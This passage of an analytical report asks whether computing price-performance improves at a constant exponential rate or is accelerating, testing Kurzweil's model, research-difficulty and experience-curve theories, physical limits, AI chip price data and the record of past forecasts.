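| New data compared with a straight line through the latest decades | Above and below it about equally often | Mostly above it, by a growing amount | Above and below it about equally often, if all those decades follow the break |

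If g rises steadily, the two-level pattern that fits it best changes level at the midpoint of the record. The best break date therefore moves one year later for every two years of data added. An analyst can check for this by repeating the search with only the data available at earlier dates.

A parabola fitted to the whole record can't distinguish a smooth acceleration from a break, although people make that comparison when they look at a century-long chart. The years after the suspected break are more informative. For computing, a suspected break in the mid-1980s leaves about 40 years of data. That is slightly less than the running example requires under a random walk with uncorrelated shocks of 0.2, and much less than it requires with shocks like those in transistor prices.

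A constant T is the hardest of the three to establish, because a test that finds no change may lack power. The width of the confidence interval therefore matters more than whether the test finds a change. With shocks of 0.2 and 43 years of data, an estimate of zero for the yearly change in g would have a 95% interval of about ±0.005. That would rule out the rise of 0.0069 in the running example, but not a rise half as large. With ten years of data, the interval would be ±0.043, wide enough for g to have started at 0.35 and either more than doubled over the decade or fallen below zero.

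## What could make the rate of decline rise or fall?

Price records for computing are too short and noisy to show whether T is shrinking smoothly. Theories of why costs fall provide another check, because each ties g to something else measurable, such as spending, research or output. We can then see whether that quantity changed as the theory requires.

### Kurzweil's feedback loop

Kurzweil's theory is that better computers help engineers to design still better ones. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* turns this into equations. V is the computing speed that a dollar buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to speed:

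V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀ · e^(c₁c₂t). Price-performance grows at the same rate as knowledge, so g equals the constant c₁c₂. The feedback loop alone therefore produces ordinary exponential growth.

The acceleration comes from an extra assumption about resources. In Edge's *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, Kurzweil explains that "as we improve the price performance, we put more resources into that technology". He calls these resources N, and assumes that they grow exponentially and multiply the speed of learning:

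N = c₃ · e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV.

The rate of decline is now

g = c₁c₂N = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t),

which makes price-performance a double exponential. In this model g is proportional to resources, so doubling the money spent on computing doubles g.

That prediction fits poorly with Kurzweil's numbers. In the formula he fitted to the twentieth century, g rises by about 1.2% a year, so resources should have grown at the same rate. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts them at about a trillion dollars a year in 2005. At 1.2% growth, the world would have spent about $280 billion on computing in 1900, when the machines on his chart were tabulators and mechanical calculators. Spending must have grown much faster. If it grew by 5% a year, g would have doubled every 14 years, instead of every 57 as in his formula.

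The result also depends on knowledge growing at a rate exactly proportional to existing knowledge. Suppose dW/dt is proportional to N · W^φ, where W is knowledge and N is resources. Kurzweil's model has φ = 1. If φ is less than 1, each advance makes the next one harder to find, and exponentially growing resources only keep the growth rate g constant in the long run, rather than raising it. If φ is more than 1, price-performance becomes infinite within a finite time, even with constant resources.

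Kurzweil calls his assumptions conservative because innovations such as better circuits and pipelining multiply one another's effects. But if each unit of knowledge multiplied speed by a fixed factor, g would be proportional to price-performance. The trend would then be hyperbolic and reach infinity at a finite date, an outcome he rejects. His second derivation adds a network effect of the form W · ln W and again gives a double exponential. He supports the added term by analogy with the value of the Internet and by its match to his data, so it is not independent evidence for a double exponential.

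### Research that keeps getting harder

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. To count researchers, they divided the total research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers by the wage of highly educated workers. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years throughout this period.

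If the growth rate of transistor counts had risen in proportion to research effort, their doubling time would have dropped from two years to about six weeks. Transistor counts are not costs, but no record of computing costs shows anything close to an 18-fold rise in g since 1971 either.

The 2017 working paper explains the steady pace with a model in which research gets harder as chips improve. With A for the number of transistors on a chip and S for research effort, the growth rate is

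g = α · S/A^β,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly research gets harder. If research effort grows at a rate s, then

(dg/dt)/g = s − βg.

So g rises when s is greater than βg, falls when s is smaller, and settles at s/β. Bloom and colleagues put s at about 0.07 and g at 0.35, which gives a β of 0.2. Research effort has to keep growing just to hold g steady, and they compare this to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who runs to stay in the same place. The table shows what the model predicts if T starts at two years and the growth of research effort then changes.

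| Yearly growth of research effort | T after 10 years | T in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.4 years | Keeps lengthening |
| 3.5% | 2.6 years | 4 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years | 2 years |
| 14% | 1.2 years | 1 year |

With a constant number of researchers, the doubling time T lengthens by about seven weeks every year. Faster growth in research effort shortens T, but only to a new constant level. For T to keep shrinking, the growth rate of research effort would have to keep rising.

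The value of β is rough because it depends on what counts as research. A narrower count gives an 8-fold rise in effort and a β of 0.14, and a broader one gives a 26-fold rise and a β of 0.22. Bloom and colleagues also assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant rate from 1971 to 2014, so their figures can explain a steady pace but can't show that the pace was steady.

AI could change the rate of decline by doing some of the research. An AI researcher and former chip designer, commenting on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, expects AI to make real contributions to chip design by 2030. The commenter thinks this may keep progress from falling far below an exponential trend, but bets against a superexponential one over the next ten years.

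In a more extreme case of the model, computers would do all the research on a constant budget, so research effort would grow at the rate g. With a β of 0.2, (dg/dt)/g would be 0.8g, and T would shrink by 0.55 years every year. This trend is hyperbolic, and T would fall from two years to zero in less than four years. The calculation assumes that nothing else limits research, including the time needed to build factories and test chips, so it is better read as a limiting case than as a forecast.

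### Learning from production

Another theory links cost to experience. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the cost of making an airplane fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubled. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested this relationship, known as Wright's law, on 51 products. If Z is everything produced so far, cost is proportional to Z^(−ω), where ω is the learning exponent. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

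g = ω · r,

where r is the growth rate of cumulative output. As long as ω is constant, g rises only if cumulative output grows at a faster *rate*. Rapid growth in output gives a high g, but steady growth, however rapid, gives a constant one.

| Technology | ω | Fall in cost per doubling of cumulative output | r | Predicted g | Actual g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.85 | 44% | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
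| DRAM | 0.68 | 38% | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Hard disks | 0.91 | 47% | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The predictions are good, but they would be good even if engineers learned nothing from production. Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cost falls exponentially and cumulative output grows exponentially for unrelated reasons, plotting cost against output always gives Wright's law, with ω equal to g/r. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared the two explanations on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast costs only slightly better than a constant exponential trend, because output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case.

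To separate them, we need cases where the growth of output changed. These are rare, partly because each year's production is only part of the cumulative total. In DRAM, for example, the growth of cumulative output varied only about half as much from year to year as the growth of yearly output. Lafond and colleagues cite a study by Magee and coauthors of technologies whose costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. This counts against Wright's law. Falling costs can also cause output to grow, since a cheaper product sells more.

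### What the AI build-out should have done to costs

The AI chip boom is one of the rare cases in which output growth changed sharply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growing 2.5-fold a year is a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year. If cumulative output grows at the same rate, the exponents in the table imply a g of 0.62 to 0.83, or a T of about 0.8 to 1.1 years.

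The actual g for AI chips between 2023 and 2025 was 0.40, and even the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval is only 0.51. The true gap is probably wider. Cumulative output roughly tripled in 2025 by Epoch AI's quarterly figures, because so few of these chips had been sold before the boom.

One explanation is that AI chips have a lower learning exponent. An ω of 0.44 (a 26% fall in cost per doubling) would match a g of 0.40. Prices may also have fallen more slowly than production costs while Nvidia earned high profits. In either case, the largest expansion of output in the industry's recent history did not bring the fast decline expected from older chips.

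Wright's law also implies that g for AI chips should now be drifting down, because sales growth has slowed. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. For g to rise, sales growth would have to speed up again, and Epoch AI notes that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

Even the current pace is hard to sustain. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, spending on chips has to grow by 68% a year, or 13-fold in five years, for the computing power sold to grow 2.5-fold a year. If growth in computing power sold slowed to 50% a year, an ω of 0.44 would reduce g to 0.18 and lengthen the doubling time T to almost four years.

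### A chain of S-curves

In Kurzweil's theory, a new computing technology takes over whenever progress in the old one levels off. Kurzweil (2002), in *Where will technology lead us?*, expects the sixth such technology, after integrated circuits, to be chips that compute in three dimensions.

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic, K/(1 + e^(−q(t−τ))), where K is the ceiling, τ is the midpoint and q is the initial growth rate. Its growth rate is q/(1 + e^(q(t−τ))), which starts near q and falls toward zero. On a logarithmic chart, a single S-curve therefore starts straight and then flattens. It never bends upward, so any acceleration has to come from the next technology.

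Over a long chain of S-curves, the average rate is

g = ln(h)/d,

where h is the factor by which each wave multiplies price-performance and d is the number of years between waves. Tenfold waves every nine years give a constant average g of 0.26 and a T of 2.7 years. If each gap were 10% shorter than the one before, the trend would be hyperbolic, with infinitely many waves in 90 years. If the gaps stayed the same but ln(h) grew by 10% with each wave, the trend would be a double exponential. Smaller waves or longer gaps would make g fall. An unbroken succession of technologies is therefore compatible with any of these trends.

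*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) gives the dates and sizes of such waves. It fits six S-curves to the number of transistors per square millimeter on the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, using chips first from Fairchild Semiconductor and then from Intel. In a typical wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. The table measures each wave's gain from the ceiling of the previous one. Burg and Ausubel print the last ceiling as 9.95 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, but their interval of 6.9 to 7.0 suggests they meant 6.95.

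| Midpoint of wave | Years since previous midpoint | Gain in density | Average T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 6 | 19-fold | 1.4 years |
| 1980 | 8 | 8-fold | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | 11 | 11-fold | 3.2 years |
| 1999 | 8 | 22-fold | 1.8 years |
| 2008 | 9 | 13-fold | 2.4 years |

The waves did not come closer together or get steadily larger. The quick wave around 1999 coincides with the fast fall in processor prices in the late 1990s, but it was slower than the 1972 wave, and the next wave was slower still. Fitting six waves takes 18 parameters, which is a lot for about fifty yearly values, so the dates and sizes of individual waves are uncertain. A simpler fit with two exponential phases also shows density growth slowing, with the doubling time rising from 17 months up to the early 1970s to 33 months afterward.

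Denser chips are only one source of cheaper computing, and Kurzweil's theory also covers larger changes, from one technology to the next. But his five technologies have only four gaps between them, which is too few to show whether the gaps are shrinking.

### Heat, factories and atoms

The clearest physical reason for a slowdown is the end of Dennard scaling. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described how to shrink a transistor without making the chip hotter. The power a transistor uses is roughly proportional to

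capacitance × voltage² × clock speed.

When a transistor's dimensions shrink by 30%, its capacitance falls by 30% and engineers can lower the voltage by 30%. They can then raise the clock speed by 43%, and the transistor still uses only half as much power. It also takes up half the area, so the heat from each square millimeter stays the same. Each generation of chips therefore had twice as many transistors in the same area, and each transistor ran 43% faster.

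In the mid-2000s voltages nearly stopped falling, because at lower voltages transistors leaked too much current even when switched off. At a constant voltage, the same shrink and the same rise in clock speed would have doubled the heat from each square millimeter, so manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds.

We can estimate what this did to g. Suppose a new generation arrives every two years, a square millimeter of chip always costs the same, and computing speed is proportional to the number of transistors times their clock speed. Then g is 0.52 and T is 1.3 years with Dennard scaling, compared with 0.35 and 2.0 years without the gains in clock speed.

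The data roughly match the drop in g expected from the end of Dennard scaling. The rough estimate of processor speed per dollar from Byrne and colleagues' data has g falling from 0.46 to 0.37 after 2004, about half the predicted drop, and using Flamm's lower performance figures brings the estimate closer to the prediction. Graphics chips, which gain more from extra transistors because they do many calculations at once, had a T of 2.1 years between 2006 and 2015. The end of Dennard scaling should lower g only once, so it can't explain why improvement in both kinds of chip slowed again after that.

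Rising factory costs could explain part of the later slowdown. *The real cost of sequencing* cites Rock's law, which holds that the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years. If a factory's output of transistors doubles every two years, the factory cost per transistor still halves every four. But if output also takes four years to double, the factory cost per transistor stops falling. Burg and Ausubel find that transistors have been shrinking markedly more slowly since 2000, and they say that even important advances, such as Intel's three-dimensional transistors, only maintained the slower pace.

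Some commenters on *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argue that harder physical limits are close. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms. Stacking them in layers, as Kurzweil expects, fits more transistors onto a chip but doesn't make them more efficient, so most would have to stay switched off to avoid overheating.

Energy sets another limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One commenter puts the practical minimum at more than 100 times the thermal energy, or at least about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. If that is right, a dollar of electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour could erase at most about 9 × 10²⁵ bits.

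A dollar spent on AI chips in late 2025 bought about 2 × 10²⁰ bit-operations over five years of continuous use. If each operation erases 100 bits, which is only a guess, the chips could become about 4,000 times cheaper before the minimum electricity needed to erase those bits cost as much as the chips. At a g of 0.40, that would take about 20 years, or less if T shrinks. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could get around the limit, but it needs more operations and more space for the same result.

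The post's author replies that price-performance depends on price as well as on physics, and that chips could become much cheaper without becoming faster. A commenter adds that Nvidia reportedly kept 80% to 90% of the H100's price as profit. Another objects that this figure may leave out the costs of testing, packaging and research, and that AMD, which made the best-value card in the post, earned only $0.4 billion in operating income on $23 billion of revenue. If competition eliminated an 80% margin, prices would fall fivefold. This one-time drop would equal about four years of progress at a g of 0.40.

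## How much does the answer change a forecast, and which model has predicted better?

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, the 2023 post whose commenters raised these physical limits, bases a forecast on a shrinking doubling time. It adds one new machine, AMD's RX 7600 gaming card, to Kurzweil's chart and concludes that the old curve still holds. If that curve continued, a dollar would buy about 1,000 times as much computing by 2030, compared with about ten times as much under a constant exponential trend.

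### Where the factor of a hundred comes from

The paper relies on a chain of S-curves, as Kurzweil does, and argues that estimates of T between two and three years come from records too short to include a change of technology. The century-long curve includes such changes, and its T in 2023 was 0.93 years.

Acceleration accounts for only a small part of the gap between the two forecasts. A tenfold gain in seven years means a T of 2.1 years. If T had stayed at 0.93 years from 2023, the gain by 2030 would be 184-fold. Letting g rise by 1.2% a year, as in Kurzweil's formula, increases that to about 230-fold. The remaining increase to 1,000-fold has no clear source. In a reply, the author called the equation "simply an eyeballed curve fit" and said the chart seemed to show about three orders of magnitude, and probably not less than two.

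So the two forecasts differ mainly in how fast costs were falling in 2023, which is easier to measure than a change in that rate.

Forecasts also depend on the starting point. The post's table of 2023 hardware gives Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card 83 trillion operations a second. A commenter pointed out that its tensor cores reach 661 trillion with 8-bit numbers, or 1,321 trillion if the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros. The table uses that last measure for the H100. Counted that way, the RTX 4090 offers ten times as much computing per dollar as the RX 7600, a difference as large as the entire gain the constant trend predicts by 2030.

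Another commenter used Wikipedia's list of cheap computing hardware to argue that progress had slowed. On that list, which mixes different kinds of machines, price-performance rose a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, again in the nine years to 2012, and again in the 11 years to the RX 7600 in 2023. In Kurzweil's formula, three such steps starting in 1997 get shorter, taking 7.9, 7.2 and 6.6 years.

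### The forecast after three years

From early 2023 to late 2025, the average purchase in Epoch AI's data improved 2.5-fold. The constant trend, with a T of 2.1 years, implies a 2.5-fold gain over that period, while a T of 0.93 years implies a 7.8-fold gain. The exact match with the constant trend is partly luck. Over the two years from the last quarter of 2023, the average improved 2.6-fold, which is closer to the 1.9-fold gain that the constant trend implies than to the 4.4-fold gain that the other trend implies.

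Kurzweil's chart shows selected machines rather than what everyone bought, so average purchases are not quite the right test. Testing the best chip measures the most computing a dollar could buy, however slowly buyers switch to it. But buyers may not be able to get the best value. For example, Google's TPU v6e leads Epoch AI's list at Google's own cost, a price that outside customers could not get.

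| Early 2023 to late 2025 | Gain in price-performance |
|---|---|
| Average purchase | 2.5-fold |
| Nvidia's H100 to its GB300 | 2.9-fold |
| Best value among Epoch AI's chips | At most 4.6-fold |
| RTX 4090 gaming card to TPU v6e | 1.2-fold |
| Implied by a constant T of 2.1 years | 2.5-fold |
| Implied by a T of 0.93 years | 7.8-fold |

The 4.6-fold figure is an upper limit because its starting value is the average for a group of chips, and the best chip in the group must have been at least as good as the average. The last chip comparison is the least favorable to the superexponential forecast. In early 2023, the RTX 4090, at $1,600, was already almost as good value as the TPU v6e was nearly three years later. Gaming cards are poor substitutes in a data center because they have less memory and are harder to link together, but the post's own forecast starts from a gaming card. Newer gaming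 cards, which Epoch AI's data leave out, may have improved more.

The result also depends on the date of the check. When the TPU v6e entered the sales data in the third quarter of 2024, the best value for money on Epoch AI's list had risen by up to 4.4-fold in a year and a half, more than the 3.1-fold gain that a T of 0.93 years implies. The best value then barely changed for more than a year. For the overall gain to match that T again by December 2026, the best chip would have to offer about 3.7 times as much value for money as the TPU v6e.

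None of these results is decisive. If yearly shocks are like those in transistor prices, the average purchase fell short of the 0.93-year path by about 2.2 standard deviations, and the best chip by about one. The thousandfold forecast is doing worse. Even starting from the 4.6-fold gain, price-performance would have to double every six or seven months from late 2025 to the start of 2030 to meet it.

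### Kurzweil's brain for $1,000

Kurzweil's dated forecasts allow a longer test. He estimated that a human brain performs 20 million billion (2 × 10¹⁶) calculations a second, and repeatedly predicted when a cheap computer would match it. The blog post *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) quotes the earliest of these predictions, from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In his 2001 essay, he expected "one Human Brain capability" for $1,000 "around the year 2023", although in another passage he expected personal computers to reach that level by around 2020. He used the 2020 date again in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). A timeline in Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil it will be everything* also gives 2020, but for half that speed.

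| Source | Calculations per second | Price | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 book | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $4,000 in 1999 dollars | 2019 |
| 2001 essay | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2023 |
| Scientific American | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | About 2020 |
| Computerwoche | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2020 |

How accurate the forecast looks depends heavily on what counts as a calculation. The 2001 essay assumes that computers after 2000 will mostly do neural-network calculations, which it predicts will be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones. So the 8-bit speed of a chip's tensor cores is a fairer measure than the speed of an ordinary processor. The 2019 blog post used an Apple desktop computer, which made the forecast look much worse than it was.

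In 2023, $1,000 in 2001 dollars bought enough RTX 4090 cards for about 7 × 10¹⁴ 8-bit operations a second, or twice that if the chip can skip zeros. The forecast for 2023 was therefore too high by a factor of 14 to 28, before counting the cost of the rest of the computer. The 1999 forecast for 2019 did no better, since even in 2023, $4,000 in 1999 dollars bought only about a seventh of the predicted speed.

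His 1999 book also correctly predicted that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations a second in 2009. Gaming cards had passed that speed for less money by 2008.

Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move the dates by relatively few years, but this holds only if the doubling time, T, is short. A 28-fold shortfall takes just over four years to make up at the doubling time his formula gives for 2023, and about eight years if T is 1.7 years.

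His formula can also show how much of the forecast error came from acceleration. For 2001 it gives 4.5 × 10⁹ calculations a second per $1,000 and a T of 1.2 years. The next table compares the formula with a trend that starts from the same point and keeps T constant.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 | |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ |
| Constant T of 1.2 years from 2001 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
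| RTX 4090, 8-bit | 0.7–1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| RX 7600, 32-bit | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The constant trend comes within about a factor of two of the 8-bit figures, while the accelerating trend is 8 to 15 times too high. Both trends are far above the 32-bit figures. On either measure, Kurzweil would have forecast 2023 more accurately if he had assumed that the acceleration stopped in 2001.

### Forecasting each decade from the one before

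The 2023 post claims that decade-long exponential forecasts made at any point in the last century would have been "consistently wrong", by a growing margin. A commenter asked how well the post's own model would have predicted past data, but the author did not test this. Nordhaus's rates of decline since 1945 allow a rough test.

Suppose three forecasters predict each decade's gain in price-performance. The first assumes g will be the same as in the previous decade. The second uses the average g since 1945. The third raises the previous decade's g by 13%, which is the increase per decade in Kurzweil's formula. The table shows by what factor each forecast of the ten-year gain would have been too high or too low.

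| Decade | Same g as before | Average g since 1945 | Rising g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955–1965 | 1.3 too high | 1.3 too high | 2.3 too high |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 too high | 2.1 too high | 3.2 too high |
| 1975–1985 | 4.3 too high | 7.2 too high | 7.0 too high |
| 1985–1995 | 194 too low | 44 too low | 147 too low |
| 1995–2005 | 3.9 too high | 5.4 too low | 10 too high |
| Typical error | 6.0 | 5.4 | 9.5 |

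The first forecaster expected too much progress in four of the five decades, so the post's claim is wrong for the years after 1945. It is right about the jump in the 1980s, which was larger than all the other errors. But expecting a steady acceleration hardly helped even then, and it made the forecast worse in every other decade. The test makes all three forecasters look better than it should, because Nordhaus estimated these rates from the whole record, and five decades are too few to rank the methods with confidence.

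Constant trends can fail badly too. AI Impacts notes that people used the old rate, a tenfold gain every four years, to predict when hardware for a humanlike AI would become cheap. That rate implied a 32-fold gain from 2011 to 2017, but the rates AI Impacts measured for the period imply a gain of 2.4-fold to 4-fold.

### Tests on dozens of technologies

Computing provides few independent decades of data, so researchers have pooled it with other technologies. They use hindcasting, which means fitting a model to the data up to some past date and comparing its forecast with what happened next. A model that fits the earlier data only by matching its noise does badly in this test.

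In a 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas for predicting cost from time, yearly production, cumulative production or a combination of these. They used data on 62 technologies, with records spanning 10 to 39 years. For each starting date, they fitted every formula to all the earlier data, then measured the error in the predicted logarithm of cost at each later date.

The square root of that error grew by about 0.025 a year. If the square root starts at 0.2, for example, and the logarithms are in base 10, the typical forecast is wrong by about 10% at first, by a factor of 1.6 after ten years and by a factor of 3.1 after twenty. The study's forecast for solar electricity, made from data up to 2009, had an expected error of a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

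Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas. Two of the formulas combined two causes, but the added complexity did not improve their forecasts. One, proposed by Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. The other did worst over long horizons, which they attribute to its extra parameter. A superexponential curve also has an extra parameter, but none of the six formulas was superexponential in time, so this is only indirect evidence against such a curve.

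Farmer and Lafond hindcast 53 technologies with the random walk described earlier. They estimated g from only the last five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. If s is the size of a typical yearly shock, m the number of yearly changes used to estimate g, and H the number of years ahead, the expected squared error in the logarithm of cost is about

s² · (H + H²/m).

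The first term comes from future shocks, which would occur even if the forecaster knew g exactly. The second comes from the error in g, which the forecast multiplies by H. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record.

The actual errors grew with H as this formula predicts, but were larger, because good years tend to follow good years. The next table includes that correlation and uses the shock size for transistor prices. It shows the factor by which a 95% interval extends above and below the central forecast. The last column shows how much a 1.2% yearly rise in g would add to price-performance if g starts at 0.40.

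| Years ahead | Interval, 9 years of data | Interval, 37 years of data | Effect of rising g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Under 1% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 6% |
| 10 | 18 | 9.5 | 29% |
| 20 | 156 | 35 | 190% |

An acceleration as slow as Kurzweil's therefore changes a ten-year forecast by far less than the forecast's ordinary uncertainty. It would matter over fifty years, but by then the forecast interval would be very wide.

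Two of Farmer and Lafond's results help show whether g changes. Forecasts improved when they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, and the improvement was about as large as expected if g is constant. If g had drifted substantially, the older data would have improved the forecasts less or even made them worse. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. If progress generally accelerated, it would have been faster than forecast.

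Some tests have had different results. The 2024 review *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison of expert forecasts and simple models for six energy technologies. All the methods underestimated how fast costs would fall. The review also describes a test in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processor transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals, but four years is too short to show much about the shape of the trend.

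### Weighting several trends

The 2023 post defends the thousandfold forecast partly by arguing that responsible forecasters must allow for technologies nobody can foresee. That is a good reason to give acceleration some weight, but not to base a forecast on acceleration alone.

A forecast of the price-performance of AI chips made at the end of 2025, starting from a g of 0.40, could assume that g stays constant, rises by 3% a year, or falls by 3% a year. How to weight these cases is a matter of judgment. This report gives the constant trend 50% because it has the best forecasting record. It gives the falling rate 30% and the rising rate 20% because research is getting harder and sales growth has slowed. *Trends in GPU price-performance* also judged a slowdown more likely than a speedup, with high uncertainty.

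| Years ahead | Falling g (30%) | Constant g (50%) | Rising g (20%) | Weighted average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 32 | 55 | 106 | 58 |
| 20 | 410 | 2,981 | 57,600 | 13,100 |

The average is a poor summary at 20 years, because almost nine-tenths of it comes from the case with a 20% weight. It is more useful to ask how likely the gain is to pass some level that matters to a decision. With the shocks in the previous table and nine years of data, the chance of at least a hundredfold gain within ten years is 22% if g falls, 34% if it is constant and 52% if it rises. The weighted chance is

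0.3 × 22% + 0.5 × 34% + 0.2 × 52% = 34%,

the same as for the constant trend alone. Over 20 years the choice of trends matters more. The chance of at least a 100,000-fold gain is 13% with all three and 9% with the constant trend alone.

Averaging a constant-trend forecast with one from Wright's law would do little to improve it. Lafond and colleagues found that when the constant trend is badly wrong, Wright's law is usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount, so the errors do not cancel.

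The forecaster should revise the weights as new prices arrive, but the weights will change slowly. If the gain after ten years turned out to be exactly 106-fold, as the rising trend predicts, that total would raise the trend's weight only from 20% to 23%.
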